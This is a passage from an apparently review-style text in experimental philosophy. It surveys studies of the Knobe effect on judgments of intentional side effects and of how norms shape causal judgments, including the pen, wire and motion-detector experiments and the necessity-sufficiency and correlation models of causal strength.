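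The rescue version is an imperfect test because participants did not fully believe that Joe was indifferent, and their average answer to whether he saw a reason against the rescue was still below the midpoint. The result for the killing is harder for Hindriks to explain, though 4.30 is only slightly above the midpoint. Cova also excluded 17 people who did not classify the death or rescue as a side effect. Excluding people for an answer they gave after reading the story can undo the benefit of random assignment if different kinds of people give that answer in the two versions.

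In a second experiment, Cova returned to the chairman and found the usual large gap, 5.35 for harm and 1.61 for help. But participants in both groups denied that the chairman saw the effect as a reason against the programme (1.65 and 1.88). This is a serious difficulty for Hindriks, whose account requires the chairman to recognise such a reason in the harm version. Hindriks could reply that participants thought the question was about whether the chairman gave the damage any weight in his decision, which he obviously did not. Since someone can recognise a reason against an act without giving it any weight, a question that separated the two would be a fairer test.

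### Whether the agent gave it any thought

Robin Scaife and Jonathan Webber think the difference depends on how people understand "I don't care". The chairman may mean that he weighed the effect and gave it very little value, or that he didn't weigh it at all. On their consideration hypothesis, people call a side effect intentional only if they think the agent gave it some importance relative to the main goal. People assume that the chairman weighed harm to the environment against the profits, because harm is a reason not to start the programme. A benefit gives him nothing to weigh, since the profits were already reason enough to go ahead. The same reasoning applies to the smoothies and lost sales, and probably to the Nazi law, which a businessman would normally think about before breaking.

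The cases of Ann and the terrorist are again hard to explain, because both obviously give the side effect a lot of thought, yet people still say that neither brings it about intentionally. Cova compared three versions of Ann's story. Thirty people read each version and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Ann's attitude to the children's sadness | She caused it intentionally | She took it into consideration |
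|---|---|---|
| Regrets it | 2.77 | 5.59 |
| Doesn't care | 4.17 | 3.90 |
| Is pleased about it | 4.43 | 5.40 |

People thought Ann gave the children less consideration when she didn't care, but they were more inclined to say she made them sad intentionally. The last row also fits the threshold account a little poorly. On that account, Ann should be far above any default when she thinks the children are annoying brats and calls their sadness "all the more reason" to fill in the pond. But her rating is only slightly higher than when she is indifferent, though with 30 people per group the true difference could be larger.

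Scaife and Webber reasoned that if the chairman also had a good side effect to ignore, people would be more inclined to believe that he really had not considered either one. They tested this with a story in which a change to a factory will increase profits, improve safety and increase pollution. Only 45% said that the chairman increased pollution intentionally, and 41% said so in a repeat of the experiment. These figures are about half that for the original harm story.

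But "increase pollution" also sounds milder than "harm the environment", so Cova compared their story with an almost identical one that left out safety. The ratings for "intentionally" hardly differed (4.96 with the safety improvement and 5.20 without), and neither did the ratings for consideration. Most people said the chairman increased pollution intentionally even in the version with two side effects.

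In Scaife and Webber's other experiment, a parent agrees, "after some consideration", to painful medical tests for a daughter, and 66% of participants said that the parent inflicted pain intentionally. Cova gave the same story to 30 people and found that only 10% answered above the midpoint, while 73% chose the lowest possible rating. Another 30 read about a parent who agrees at once and doesn't care about the pain. They gave this parent much lower ratings for consideration (3.13 compared with 4.90), but their ratings for "intentionally" were no lower. It isn't clear why the same story produced such different results in the two studies. Cova's samples are small, but a drop from two-thirds to a tenth is too large to put down to chance.

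### The agent's deeper values

People may also be judging what the chairman is like. Chandra Sripada proposed that they call an outcome intentional when it fits the agent's "deep self", meaning his most deeply held values. A man who says he doesn't care at all about the environment seems to have values hostile to it. Harming the environment fits those values and helping it doesn't, so people call only the harm intentional. On this view, people use moral knowledge to work out what sort of man the chairman is, but their own opinion of the outcome doesn't otherwise affect their answer.

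The account explains several of the stories that are difficult for other accounts. Making children sad does not fit Ann's values, and saving Americans does not fit the terrorist's. It even gives the right result for the racist Joe, whose beliefs fit the black workman's death better than his rescue.

It has more difficulty with a version of the New Jersey story by Jennifer Wright and John Bengson. The head of a company says she doesn't care about sales in New Jersey and only wants as much profit as possible. When sales there fall, most people say she decreased them intentionally, but when sales rise, most don't say she increased them intentionally. If anything, higher sales fit her values better than lower sales do, since she wants profit.

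Tannenbaum's result is also a problem, because it shows that answers depend on the reader's own values. A defender could say that people who love the environment read the same story and see the chairman as more hostile. Cova points out that these participants were more likely to say he wanted to harm the environment, but their values made no difference to how much they thought he wanted to help it. Their values did affect whether they said he helped it intentionally.

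### Whether moral judgment has an influence of its own

Sripada, Guglielmo and Malle are among the researchers who think that people's impressions of the chairman's mind can explain the whole asymmetry. Guglielmo and Malle tested this view with a new help story, in which the chairman is glad to help the environment. Participants thought he wanted the benefit about as much as other participants thought the original chairman wanted the harm (average ratings of 3.67 and 3.55). If only desire mattered, the answers about intention should have matched as well. But 56% said that the glad chairman helped intentionally, while 87% said that the original chairman harmed intentionally. The threshold account predicts such a gap, because the same amount of desire is further above the low default for harming than the high default for helping.

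Guglielmo and Malle also questioned whether people really think that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, or only say so because they have to answer yes or no. They asked participants whether it was most accurate to say that he harmed the environment "willingly", "knowingly", "intentionally" or "purposefully". Most participants (86%) chose "knowingly", and only 1% chose "intentionally".

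The method may miss some judgments that people make, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that the usual question exaggerates the effect. Cova tested the method on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a *means* of making a profit. Almost every philosopher would call this harm intentional, but participants again rarely chose "intentionally". Perhaps people don't think that means are intentional, but it seems more likely that the method missed their judgments, because someone who has to choose the best of four descriptions may pass over another that is also true.

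In 2016 Cova, Anthony Lantian and Jordane Boudesseul published three studies of these two objections. The first found that the standard questions do not overstate how far people regard the side effect as intentional. The other two measured participants' moral evaluations and a wide range of non-moral factors, such as what participants thought the agent wanted and believed. Even after the researchers took the non-moral factors into account, moral evaluations accounted statistically for part of the difference in judgments of intention between participants who read about a good side effect and those who read about a bad one. Cova identifies the important evaluations as expectations about what the agent ought to want, as the threshold account requires.

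These studies make it hard to maintain that people are judging only the chairman's state of mind, but they are less decisive about how moral judgment affects the answers. People may judge the harm more harshly because they have already decided it was intentional. Ratings of desire are also imprecise. If a questionnaire captures only part of what people think the chairman wants, the rest may appear in the analysis as an effect of morality, because moral judgments are related to the desires people attribute to him. The matched desires in Guglielmo and Malle's experiment have the same weakness, though it would take a lot of measurement error to explain the gap of 31 percentage points.

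### What the agent is trying to achieve

The accounts so far concentrate on the side effect rather than the main goal, which in the chairman story is always profit. Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2019), in *The Significance of the Relationship between Main Effects and Side Effects*, tried other goals with Polish participants. They ran the same experiment twice, once with 188 students in Warsaw and once with 186 people approached near railway stations in Warsaw and Łódź.

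One group read the usual story. Another read about the chairman of a hospital who approves a drug for pancreatic cancer, knowing that it will also cause, or cure, pneumonia. A third group read the usual story with its two effects swapped, so that the chairman approves a programme to help the environment, knowing that it will also cause losses, or increase profits, and says that he doesn't care about the money. Participants rated the side effect from −3 (definitely not intentional) to +3 (definitely intentional).

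| Main goal and side effect | Students: bad / good side effect | Gap | Station: bad / good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit; environment | +1.36 / −1.16 | 2.52 | +1.94 / −1.06 | 3.00 |
| Cancer cure; pneumonia | +0.84 / −0.78 | 1.62 | +0.36 / −0.39 | 0.75 |
| Environment; money | +1.65 / +0.39 | 1.26 | +0.26 / +0.16 | 0.10 |

At the stations, the swap removed the asymmetry, and the cancer story reduced it until it was no longer statistically significant. Among the students, both asymmetries were smaller than usual but still significant. Waleszczyński and colleagues write that the swap cancels the asymmetry, but that is true only of the station sample.

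They conclude that people respond to the moral relation between the main effect and the side effect. The cancer story supports this fairly well. The hospital chairman foresees the pneumonia, which is clearly a cost and a reason against the drug, and he says he doesn't care about it. Machery and Hindriks should both expect people to say he caused it intentionally, but the people at the stations were close to undecided.

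The swapped story is harder to interpret because it also changes the subject of the question. Participants now judge whether the chairman intentionally made or lost money, which matters less morally than the environment. Much of the change in answers came from people being more willing to call the good side effect intentional. They may not have believed a company chairman who says he doesn't care about profits.

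Joshua Shepherd's 2011 study, which Wagner (2014) discusses in *Explaining the Knobe effect*, varied the goal, the side effect and the agent's attitude separately. The value of the goal affected answers about bad side effects but not good ones. The seriousness of the harm also mattered. When a city planner cleaned up toxic waste, 68% of participants said he intentionally poisoned the groundwater as a side effect, but only 48% said he intentionally increased joblessness.

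Shepherd found that the chairman's attitude mattered mainly for good side effects. When the chairman called the benefit to the environment great news, 62.5% said he helped intentionally, compared with 34% when he didn't care. Feeling terrible about a harm made no significant difference. This is a problem for the threshold account, which predicts that the agent's attitude should matter for harms as well as benefits. It also conflicts with the large effect of regret that Guglielmo and Malle found, so differences in the stories or the wording probably matter.

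Wagner suggests that people compare the agent's priorities with the ones they would accept. If the side effect is worse than failing to reach the goal, they expect the agent not to act. The chairman puts profit above the environment in both versions, and people disapprove of this whether the environment gains or loses. Wagner treats "intentionally" as a way of expressing blame, but the point about priorities doesn't depend on that. The threshold account could include this point if its default depended on what is at stake. People may expect a doctor to be strongly against causing pneumonia for profit, but more willing to accept it as a side effect of curing cancer.

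In the table below, "partly" means that an account predicts the result only with an addition or under one interpretation. A dash means that it makes no clear prediction. The column for normative reasons uses Hindriks's later, shorter rule.

| Result | Shifting threshold | Trade-off | Normative reasons | Consideration | Deep self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms intentionally but does not help intentionally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
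| Ann acts less intentionally if she regrets the effect | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terrorist does not save the Americans intentionally | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Racist Joe's killing is more intentional than his rescue | Yes | Partly | No | – | Yes |
| Executive violates the Nazi law intentionally but does not fulfil it intentionally | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| Paying an extra dollar is intentional but getting a free cup is not | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
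| Lowering sales is intentional but raising them is not | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Readers' own values affect their answers | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| A better main goal makes a harm less intentional | Partly | No | No | – | – |
| A lucky shot is intentional if it kills but not if it wins a contest | No | No | No | No | No |

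## Norm violators are picked out as causes

Norms also affect what people call a cause. When answers about intention change with morality, critics can reply that people see the agent's mind differently in the two versions of the story. That reply is harder to make about causes, because some of the experiments involve wires and rolling balls, which have no minds.

### One cause among many

A forest fire that starts with a lightning strike also depends on oxygen and dry wood, but people usually say that the lightning caused it. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for picking out one of the factors an outcome depended on as "the cause". *Plural Causes* (2026) reports that people also readily select several.

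Philosophers have mostly treated causal selection as a distraction. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that nobody has a right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of counterfactual dependence, said he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination". *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, by Bebb and Beebee, discusses egalitarianism, the view that the ordinary concept of causation treats all these conditions alike. On this view, the causes of an email being sent include the click on the button, the electricity in the laptop and the absence of a hungry lion.

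In one of their cases, Jack promises to water his neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have survived if Jack had watered it, and also if the Queen had. Many philosophers find it natural to say that Jack's failure caused the death and the Queen's did not. If that is literally true, then what caused the death depends on who had promised what. Had the Queen made the promise instead, her failure would have been the cause, even if she and Jack had otherwise behaved in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that causation is a relation in nature, like distance, that holds regardless of people's interests. An egalitarian concept of causation is also useful in practice, because a court may need to know what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it decides whether the defendant is legally culpable.

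Hitchcock and Knobe agree that the outcome depends equally on all the factors. But they argue that if people only wanted to know about dependence, they would not need a further concept of the cause. Calling the professor's act the cause of the pen shortage directs attention to the best thing to change. Stopping the assistant from taking a pen would also have prevented the shortage, but it would have inconvenienced someone who was following the rules.

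Experiments cannot easily settle this dispute, because someone may believe that both acts caused the problem and still mention only the one worth mentioning. Bebb and Beebee therefore doubt that the usual questions can distinguish the two views.

### Pens, drugs and wires

In 2008 Knobe and Fraser published the first study of the pen story, in which the rules allow the assistant, but not the professor, to take a pen. Each of 18 undergraduates rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant. The sample was tiny, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later papers that found the same kind of effect, which they consider one of the most robust results in experimental philosophy.

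Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) point out in *The good, the bad, and the timely* that the two acts are equally typical, so frequency does not explain the difference. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two further versions that isolate the effect of the rule. In one, professors always take pens and assistants never do, so the assistant's act is unusual, but people still tended to name the professor as the cause. In the other, both are allowed to take pens, and people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem.

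People may simply be blaming the professor. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people using two stories in which nobody is to blame for the outcome. In the first, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if both the pharmacist and the attending doctor sign. The pharmacist signs as usual. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery (3.9) than the pharmacist's (2.5). Two things weaken this evidence. The doctor's rating is just below the midpoint, so people did not on the whole agree that he caused the recovery. The two roles also differ in more than the policy, since the doctor judges whether the drug suits the patient and the pharmacist only checks the stock.

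The second story avoids that problem because nobody can blame a wire. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The designers meant the black wire to touch it and the red wire to stay elsewhere. One day both touch it, so the red wire violates a norm of proper functioning. The average rating was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black one.

The survey included 327 people with philosophy doctorates or professorships, and their ratings differed in the same direction. The paper reports the same two averages for them in both stories (5.3 and 3.5) but very different test statistics, so one pair of averages may be a copying error.

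Norms also affect ratings of failures to act, like those in the story of the plant. In another experiment by Knobe, a machine breaks down because nobody has oiled it. Oiling it is Lauren's job, not Jane's. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating for "Lauren caused the machine to break down" was 3.34, and for the same statement about Jane it was 0.37.

In 2019, Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips compared people and objects more directly, using stories about agents who act immorally and stories about objects that malfunction. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues write in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* that participants tended to pick the norm violator as the cause in both kinds of story. Critics reply that the verbs in such stories can make an object sound like an agent.

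### Balls that have not yet reached the goal

To avoid the influence of wording, Henne and colleagues showed people videos in which two balls collide and one heads for a forked tube that leads to a goal. A paddle either moves to block one end of the tube or stays where it is, and the video stops before the ball reaches the goal. Participants then complete the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube or some other event. Because the outcome has not happened yet, they cannot be reacting to it with blame, although they might anticipate blaming someone.

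In the first experiment, 275 people watched three such videos twice. Before one viewing they learned that the balls were not supposed to collide, and before the other that the paddle was supposed to do something different from what it did. In all three videos, people were more likely to choose whichever event broke the norm. Changing the norm multiplied the odds of choosing one event over the other by about 3 to 14, depending on the video. Two more experiments, with 359 and 365 people, found the same effect and a separate tendency to choose whichever event happened last.

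A weakness of these three experiments is that people may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to use the norm. Everyone saw every video under both norms, and the instructions stated the norm, tested people on it and then repeated it.

The fourth experiment did not have this problem, because it never stated a rule and each of the 211 participants saw only one condition. Half of them first watched five videos in which the balls never collided. The other half watched five in which the balls collided and the paddle always moved to block the way. In the final video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. On average, the first group had rated a collision as 18% likely and the second group had rated it as 97% likely. People again tended to choose the event that broke the pattern they had seen.

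For half of the participants, the balls had smiley faces, and the instructions said that people were controlling them. These participants were more inclined to say that one ball hit the other intentionally, but their choice of cause did not differ significantly from that of the other participants. A result less favourable to Henne and colleagues is that the effect of the norm was no longer significant when they took into account how responsible participants held the first ball for the outcome. Judgments of responsibility might drive the choice of a cause or simply follow from it.

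### When either factor would be enough

In the stories about the pens, the drug and the wires, the outcome needs both factors. Researchers call this a conjunctive structure. In a disjunctive structure, either factor is enough by itself.

Icard and colleagues compared the two structures with four pairs of stories. In one pair, Billy and Suzy share an office with a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to arrive at nine. In some versions Billy is supposed to arrive then too, and in others he has been told not to. Both arrive at nine, and the detector goes off. In the conjunctive version, it goes off only if more than one person enters, while in the disjunctive version one person is enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

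The researchers recruited 480 people and analysed the answers of the 426 who correctly answered two questions about the story. When the outcome needed both people, participants were more inclined to say that Billy had caused it if he broke a rule (an average of 5.61) than if he didn't (3.37). When either person was enough, they were less inclined to say so if he broke the rule (3.25) than if he didn't (4.18).

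Blame does not easily explain this reversal. Billy breaks the same rule in both structures, so he should be at least somewhat blameworthy in both, and a desire to blame him should never lower his rating. Icard and colleagues had predicted the result from a formula for how people imagine alternatives to what happened.

A second experiment used events that were unlikely instead of forbidden, and the pattern was the same but weaker. In the conjunctive stories, the average was 5.58 for an unlikely event and 4.58 for a likely one. In the disjunctive stories, the averages were 3.89 and 4.67. This time 110 of the 480 people failed the check questions. The published statistics imply that 204 people remained in the conjunctive groups and 166 in the disjunctive ones. If the groups started out about equal, the disjunctive groups lost roughly twice as many people, so the reversal in the disjunctive stories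 comes from a more selected set of people than the usual effect.

Blame and praise may still have some influence of their own. Among the conjunctive stories about rule-breaking, the violation raised the rating least in the only one with a good outcome, where a car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

### One person's violation lowers another's rating

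In *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) is named for this pattern, in which one person's violation makes someone else seem less of a cause.

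In Kominsky and colleagues' first experiment, 60 people read about Bill and Sue, who want a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique shop, and Bill either buys the right one from a friend or steals it. The average rating for "Sue caused them to possess the paired set" was 4.40 when Bill bought his bookend and 3.37 when he stole it, although Sue did the same thing in both versions. The researchers had intended the outcome to be neutral, but participants thought it was bad to own the pair if Bill had stolen half of it, so they might have lowered Sue's rating to excuse her.

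The next experiment, with 120 people, tested this explanation by including a clearly good outcome. Billy and Suzy log in to a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes emails containing either dangerous viruses or important customer information. When the emails contained viruses, Suzy had nothing to be excused for, but people still rated her as less of a cause if Billy had broken a rule by logging in (2.90) than if he hadn't (4.27).

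Kominsky and colleagues then used the motion detector to test whether the effect depends on causal structure. They ran the same test for statistical norms with a story about a game. Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number or, in the disjunctive version, if either happens. The set number is either 2, which the dice are very likely to exceed, or 11, which they are very unlikely to exceed. Participants rated whether Alex won "because of the coin flip".

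The table combines these results with those of Icard and colleagues. In each pair of averages, the first is for stories with a violation or an unlikely event and the second is for stories without one.

| Factor that participants rated | Outcome needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Person who may break a rule | 5.61 / 3.37 | 3.25 / 4.18 |
| Event that may be unlikely | 5.58 / 4.58 | 3.89 / 4.67 |
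| Suzy, when Billy may break a rule | 2.46 / 4.11 | 4.53 / 4.62 |
| Coin flip, when the dice roll may be unlikely | 2.88 / 5.19 | 4.46 / 4.27 |

In the last column, where either person's action is enough to produce the outcome, breaking the rule lowers Billy's causal rating, but Suzy's does not rise. This counts against the idea that the two share a fixed amount of causation, so that Suzy's share has to shrink when Billy's grows.

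Kominsky and colleagues attribute the difference to whether Suzy's arrival would still have set off the detector if Billy had behaved properly. If the detector needs two people, her arrival was enough only because Billy came in when he shouldn't have. People readily imagine him staying away, in which case she would not have set it off. If the detector needs only one person, she would have set it off whatever he did.

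### The person who stops a rescue

Philosophers call it double prevention when one person stops another from preventing an outcome. For example, Mike accidentally knocks over a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack is about to catch it when Peter bumps into him, and the bottle spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually rate Mike as more of a cause. Many researchers have concluded that people think of causes as transferring force or energy, as Mike did to the bottle and Peter did not.

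*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this preference depends on how normal the attempted rescue was. In the first experiment, 626 people rated Mike or Peter on a scale from 0 to 1. When Peter pushed Jack on purpose and Jack was slow and the bottle hard to reach, the averages were 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter. When Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily reach the bottle, the averages were closer, at 0.69 and 0.60. But a juggler is also more likely to make the catch, so people may simply have thought that Peter's push made more of a difference.

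A second experiment used five new stories with 2,086 people, and at least one of the stories is a cleaner test. James does paperwork all morning, which always makes him tired. After lunch he orders a coffee, but a bad-tempered barista secretly gives him decaffeinated, and he is tired all afternoon. In one version James drinks coffee every day and in the other he almost never does, but the day's events are the same in both. People rated the barista as more of a cause relative to the paperwork when James drank coffee every day. Some may have thought that a habitual drinker suffers more from missing a cup, though the story does not mention this.

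When the attempted prevention was normal, the person who stopped it averaged 0.82 across the five stories, and the original cause averaged 0.67. When the attempt was abnormal, the two were about equal, at 0.71 and 0.73 respectively. The change was in the predicted direction in every story, but the evidence for it was strong in only three. In one of the other two, people clearly favoured the person who stopped the prevention even when the attempt was abnormal.

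The result counts against the idea that people look only for transfers of force or energy when they judge causes. Jack never touched the bottle and James never drank any caffeine, but how normal it would have been for them to do so affected what people called a cause of the spill or the tiredness.

### Whether beliefs about dependence change too

These experiments show that norms affect which factor people name as a cause. It would be more worrying if norms also changed people's beliefs about what depended on what, because people use those beliefs to make predictions. Someone who thought that the pens would have lasted if the professor had taken none, but not if the assistant had taken none, would be making a factual mistake.

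The effect does not seem to require any such mistake. In their experiments, Icard and colleagues analyzed responses only from participants who correctly answered a question about the causal structure, such as how many people it took to set off the motion detector. These participants still gave different ratings depending on whether Billy had broken a rule.

In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery tested whether morality affects how people learn causal relations from observation. In their first experiment, 63 students read about Jones, who wants to ruin his neighbour's search for a cancer cure by killing some rare orchids. He injects liquid from a stolen bottle labelled "poison" into a greenhouse hose, but the bottle may actually contain poison, fertiliser or water. The students then looked at 48 cases, each showing whether a plant had received the liquid and what had happened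 to it, and rated the liquid's effect from −100 to +100. They also did the same task with a morally neutral story, in which a doctor investigates whether a plant gives villagers a rash.

In some sequences, the outcome occurred in 75% of the cases with the suspected cause and 25% of those without it. In others, these figures were reversed or both were 50%. The students' ratings followed the frequencies and did not differ detectably between the moral and the neutral story. A second experiment with 48 students, in which Jones sabotages a company by pruning its plants, had the same result. A moderate effect would almost certainly have shown up in samples of this size, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

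Danks and colleagues then replaced the individual cases with a verbal summary, for example that "most" of the exposed plants had died, and gave 191 people the orchid story or the rash story. This time ratings were higher in the moral story. They conclude that norms probably do not affect causal learning from experience, and that their influence may be limited to causal thinking that relies heavily on language.

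The verbal experiment is weak evidence for that contrast. In the published materials, the neutral story's summary for "about half" repeats the wording for "a few". The two ratings are nearly identical (−1.77 and −1.90 on a scale from −10 to +10), so participants probably read the wrong text, and the largest difference between the moral and neutral stories is unreliable. The instructions for the moral story also reversed the descriptions of the ends of the scale. A label that says "poison" is also a factual reason to expect dead plants. Seeing forty-eight cases could easily outweigh that hint, while reading a word like "most" might not, so the difference may have little to do with morality.

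The two experiments with individual cases are more informative, but they don't conflict with the pen study. Participants judged whether a single candidate cause, either a liquid or a method of pruning, affects plants in general. They didn't choose among several factors that had all contributed to one event. The experiments suggest that people can disapprove strongly of Jones and still learn accurately what his liquid does.

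Researchers can be less certain of what participants believe about dependence in a single event, because readers don't always accept what a story implies. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Henne and O'Neill in which people were more ready to agree that an outcome depended on the person who set it in motion than on the person who stopped the rescue, although it depended on both. These ratings partly explained why people saw the first person as more of a cause. The two people differed in their causal roles, so the study does not show that norms influence beliefs about dependence in the same way. But given its results, researchers cannot assume that participants in the pen study thought the shortage depended equally on the professor and the assistant.

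## Calculating causal strength from imagined alternatives

If people believe that the pen shortage depended equally on the professor and the assistant, they need some other reason to call only the professor its cause. Several researchers think the reason is the alternatives people imagine. People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule and leaving the pens alone, but they are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving them alone, because assistants are allowed to take pens. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas that predict how strongly people will rate each factor as a cause.

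### Which alternatives are worth considering

*Cause and Norm* gives an informal version of the theory. It separates whether a counterfactual is true from whether it is worth thinking about, and holds that norms affect the second. People mostly consider alternatives in which something normal replaces something abnormal. This also helps explain why the assassin counts as a cause of the victim's death even though an accomplice stands ready with more poison. The death doesn't depend on the assassin in the actual situation, but it does in a more normal one where nobody is waiting to step in.

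Hitchcock and Knobe think the concept of a cause is useful because it directs attention to the best thing to change. They don't claim that people consciously look for such a thing, or that this is what the word "cause" means. Events in distant galaxies have causes, even though nobody can change them.

This rationale works best when the outcome needs both factors. When one person is enough to set off the motion detector, people rate Billy as less of a cause if he breaks a rule by entering, even though he is still the one who should have acted differently. To explain this reversal, the theory needs an account of how people use the alternatives they imagine.

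### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues propose that people check whether a factor was necessary for an outcome and whether it was sufficient. A factor was necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it. It was sufficient if, with the factor present, the outcome would still have occurred had other conditions been somewhat different.

To check whether a factor was necessary, people keep everything else as it actually was, because a factor that made a difference only by luck still made a difference. But they let the background vary when they check whether the factor was sufficient. Oxygen scores low on sufficiency because it leads to a forest fire only if something ignites the wood.

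Suppose that two factors, A and B, both occurred. Let P(A) be the normality of A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat it as the chance that someone who imagines the situation will imagine A happening. The calculation for A then has four steps:

1. Imagine a situation in which A happens, with probability P(A), or does not happen.
2. If A does not happen, keep B as it was. Score one point if the outcome fails to occur.
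3. If A happens, imagine B afresh, with probability P(B). Score one point if the outcome occurs.
4. Repeat this many times. The average score is A's causal strength.

In the long run, the average approaches a weighted sum:

Strength of A = (1 − P(A)) × necessity + P(A) × sufficiency

When the outcome needs both factors, A's necessity is 1, because the outcome cannot occur without it. Its sufficiency is P(B), because A works only if B is there too. When either factor is enough, A's necessity is 0, because B would have produced the outcome anyway, and its sufficiency is 1. This gives two simple formulas:

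- Outcome needs both factors: strength of A = (1 − P(A)) + P(A)P(B)
- Either factor is enough: strength of A = P(A)

For example, suppose an outcome needs both A, which is abnormal, with P(A) = 0.1, and B, which is normal, with P(B) = 0.9. Someone judges A by imagining 100 situations. In 90 of them, A does not happen and neither does the outcome, which scores 90 points. A happens in the other 10, and B also happens in 9 of those, which adds 9 points. A's strength is therefore 99/100, or 0.99. To judge B, the person imagines 10 situations without B, which score 10 points, and 90 with it. A also happens in only 9 of those 90, so B's strength is 19/100, or 0.19.

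If either factor is enough, A scores 0 in each of the 90 situations without it and 1 in each of the 10 with it, so its strength is 0.1. B's strength, calculated the same way, is 0.9. The abnormal factor is therefore the weaker cause when either factor is enough, though it is the stronger cause when both are needed.

The formulas also explain why Billy's rule-breaking lowers Suzy's rating only when the detector needs two people. A is now Suzy's arrival, with P(A) = 0.9. If Billy's arrival is equally normal, P(B) is also 0.9, and Suzy's causal strength is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If he breaks a rule and P(B) falls to 0.1, her strength drops to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. When one person is enough, P(B) does not appear in the formula, so her strength stays at 0.9 whether or not Billy breaks a rule.

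These values are invented, but the game with a coin and two dice has real ones. A good flip has a probability of 0.5. The dice total more than 2 in 35 cases out of 36, and more than 11 in one. If Alex needs both a good flip and a good roll, the coin's causal strength is 0.99 when the roll is likely and 0.51 when it is unlikely. If either is enough, the coin's strength is 0.5 in both cases. The ratings that Kominsky and colleagues collected follow the same pattern, with a large drop when Alex needs both and hardly any change when either is enough.

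When Icard and colleagues designed their measure, they already knew that people give abnormal factors higher causal ratings when the outcome needs both factors, and that superseding occurs in one structure but not in the other. Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so the measure's most impressive success is predicting that the first effect reverses when either factor is enough, which nobody had tested. The older measures of causal strength that they examined reproduced at most two of the three known effects.

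### A correlation across imagined situations

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed a different calculation called the counterfactual effect-size model. In this model, a person imagines many situations, changes the candidate cause in each and notes how much the outcome changes. The causal strength is the average change, adjusted for how much the cause and the outcome vary across the imagined situations. If nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, the causal strength equals the correlation between them.

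In the same 100 imagined situations, with P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.9, both factors happen in 9, A alone in 1, B alone in 81 and neither in 9. If the outcome needs both factors, it occurs in 9 of the 10 situations with A and in none of the 90 without it, so the correlation between A and the outcome is 0.94. The outcome occurs in 9 of the 90 situations with B and in none of the 10 without it, so its correlation with B is 0.10. If either factor is enough, the correlations are 0.10 for A and 0.94 for B.

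So the models agree about this example, though they disagree about some others. The table gives the causal strength of A for four combinations of normality.

| P(A) | P(B) | Both needed: necessity-sufficiency | Both needed: correlation | Either enough: necessity-sufficiency | Either enough: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
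| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, added the assumption that people imagine alternatives fairly close to what actually happened. In their model, people keep the actual event for each factor with probability *s* and otherwise imagine it afresh, with more normal events being more likely. The assumption comes from earlier work by Lucas and Kemp on how people judge what would have happened if something had been different.

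In Quillien and Lucas's experiments, an *s* of 0.73 worked best. If a factor happened and has a normality of 0.1, people then imagine it happening with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.76. In the worked example, the correlations become 0.95 for A and 0.28 for B when the outcome needs both, and 0.14 for A and 0.49 for B when either is enough. The differences between A and B change in size but not in direction.

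### Where the two models disagree

Two of the differences in the table are large. When either factor alone is enough for the outcome, the necessity-sufficiency measure gives A the same strength however normal B is, but the correlation model gives A less strength if B is normal. When the outcome needs both factors and both are abnormal, the necessity-sufficiency measure rates each as a strong cause (0.91), but the correlation model gives each only 0.30.

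In 2019 Adam Morris and colleagues published an experiment that tested enough combinations of probabilities to compare the models. Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one version he wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the first and a blue one from the second, and in the other either ball is enough. The researchers varied the proportion of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100%, and participants rated how much drawing the green ball caused him to win.

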